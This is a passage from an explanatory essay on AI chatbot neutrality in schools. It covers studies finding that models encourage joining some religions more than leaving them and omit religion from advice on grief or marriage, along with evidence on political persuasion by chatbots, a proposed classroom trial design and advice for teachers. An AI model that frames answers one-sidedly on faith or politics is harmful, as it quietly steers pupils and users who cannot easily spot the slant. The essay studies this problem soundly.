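A short lesson about AI might also help. Velez and colleagues cite *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which Reed Orchinik and David Rand wrote in 2026. A school would need to know whether such a lesson makes pupils better at judging arguments or only more suspicious.

### Advice about religion

Religion provides a test of neutrality outside party politics. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, describes two papers from May 2026. For one of them, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, researchers asked 20 models 182 pairs of questions about changing religion. The second question in each pair reversed the direction of the change. The models were generally more encouraging about joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í Faith than about leaving them. The pattern was reversed for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's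 Witnesses.

A single user would find this lack of even-handedness hard to spot. A pupil thinking of becoming a Sikh, for example, has no reason to ask how the chatbot would advise a Sikh thinking of leaving the faith.

The other paper, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, examined what models leave out. Researchers asked 27 models 150 questions about personal and ethical matters, and compared the answers with the expectations of 1,125 people from 14 religious categories. The models mentioned religion less often than these people expected, particularly on grief, marriage, family conflict and addiction. If a chatbot advises a grieving pupil about sleep and counselling but not about prayer or mourning rites, it has treated grief as a secular problem without saying anything against religion.

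How much religion a neutral answer should include depends on whose expectations are the baseline, and the survey's respondents might expect more or less than a particular class would. As Brown describes them, both papers measured what models write, not whether users change their beliefs. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown interviewed, thinks a chatbot's influence grows with repeated use. That is plausible, but Velez and colleagues found no clear growth in influence over eight weeks of political persuasion.

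### From adults to pupils

Pupils could be easier to influence than the adults in these experiments, because many know less about politics and a school may have recommended the chatbot, or harder, because they can discuss its answers with classmates and a teacher. Republicans who used the conservative version of GPT-3.5 hardly changed their views on conservative topics, probably because they already agreed with it. Chinese students who accept the official account might likewise change little after using a specialised model, but that would not make the model neutral.

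The short experiments also leave the effect of a whole school year unclear. Suppose pupils have one persuasive chat a month for nine months, each chat moves opinion by 1 unit, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month. The total after the last chat would be:

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁸ ≈ 1.7 units

If the remaining 40% of each shift were instead permanent, the total would be 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.2 units. A follow-up after one month cannot distinguish between these patterns.

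None of the persuasion experiments described here took place in a school or lasted a school year. Song cites research by Garg and Garg (2023) in which Indian students who used ChatGPT understood political concepts better than students who did not. This comparison does not test whether the chatbot's balance made a difference.

A direct test would give some classes a balanced chatbot and others a one-sided one, with the same teachers, topics and textbooks as far as possible. Researchers would need to assign whole classes, because pupils talk to each other. Classmates also tend to resemble one another, so a class of 30 provides less information than 30 unrelated pupils. If *m* is the class size and *ρ* measures how similar classmates' opinions are, researchers need more pupils by a factor of:

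1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 3.9. A trial with 40 classes would then have a margin of error of about 0.22 standard deviations, which is too wide to detect an effect like the one in the social media test. With 200 classes, the margin would be about 0.10. The researchers should also test factual knowledge and ask pupils to explain the view they reject, because a change of opinion can be a sign of learning.

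### Advice for teachers

OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT biased?* tells educators that ChatGPT is skewed towards Western views and may reinforce a user's strong political opinions. It suggests that teachers have students analyse a ChatGPT essay that favours one viewpoint. OpenAI cites no test of this exercise. An essay with an obvious slant may also be poor practice for spotting the subtle framing that influenced people's budgets.

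Song recommends comparing a chatbot's answer with other sources, including non-Western and marginalised voices, but did not try this with the students. Song also cites an exercise from Casey (2024) in which 25 students used ChatGPT to draft a policy brief for an Australian minister and then wrote about the experience. In their essays and group discussions, the students found that its recommendations often lacked sound analysis and nuance. Students can evidently find such faults when a course gives them time to look, but this does not show that they would resist a slanted answer elsewhere.

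A class could also compare models from different countries and try to explain any differences. But where Chinese and American models agree, as they may on divorce, pupils could mistake the agreement for neutrality, so the teacher should add a textbook, a survey or a person who disagrees with both.

A school has better experimental support for instructing the chatbot to present both sides than for relying on pupils to notice a slant. In the American experiment on policy proposals, a model with that instruction had no detectable effect on opinion, and in the social media test, a balanced account moved people less than a positive one. A teacher should still read a few answers before the lesson, because a model can follow the instruction yet leave out one side's best argument.
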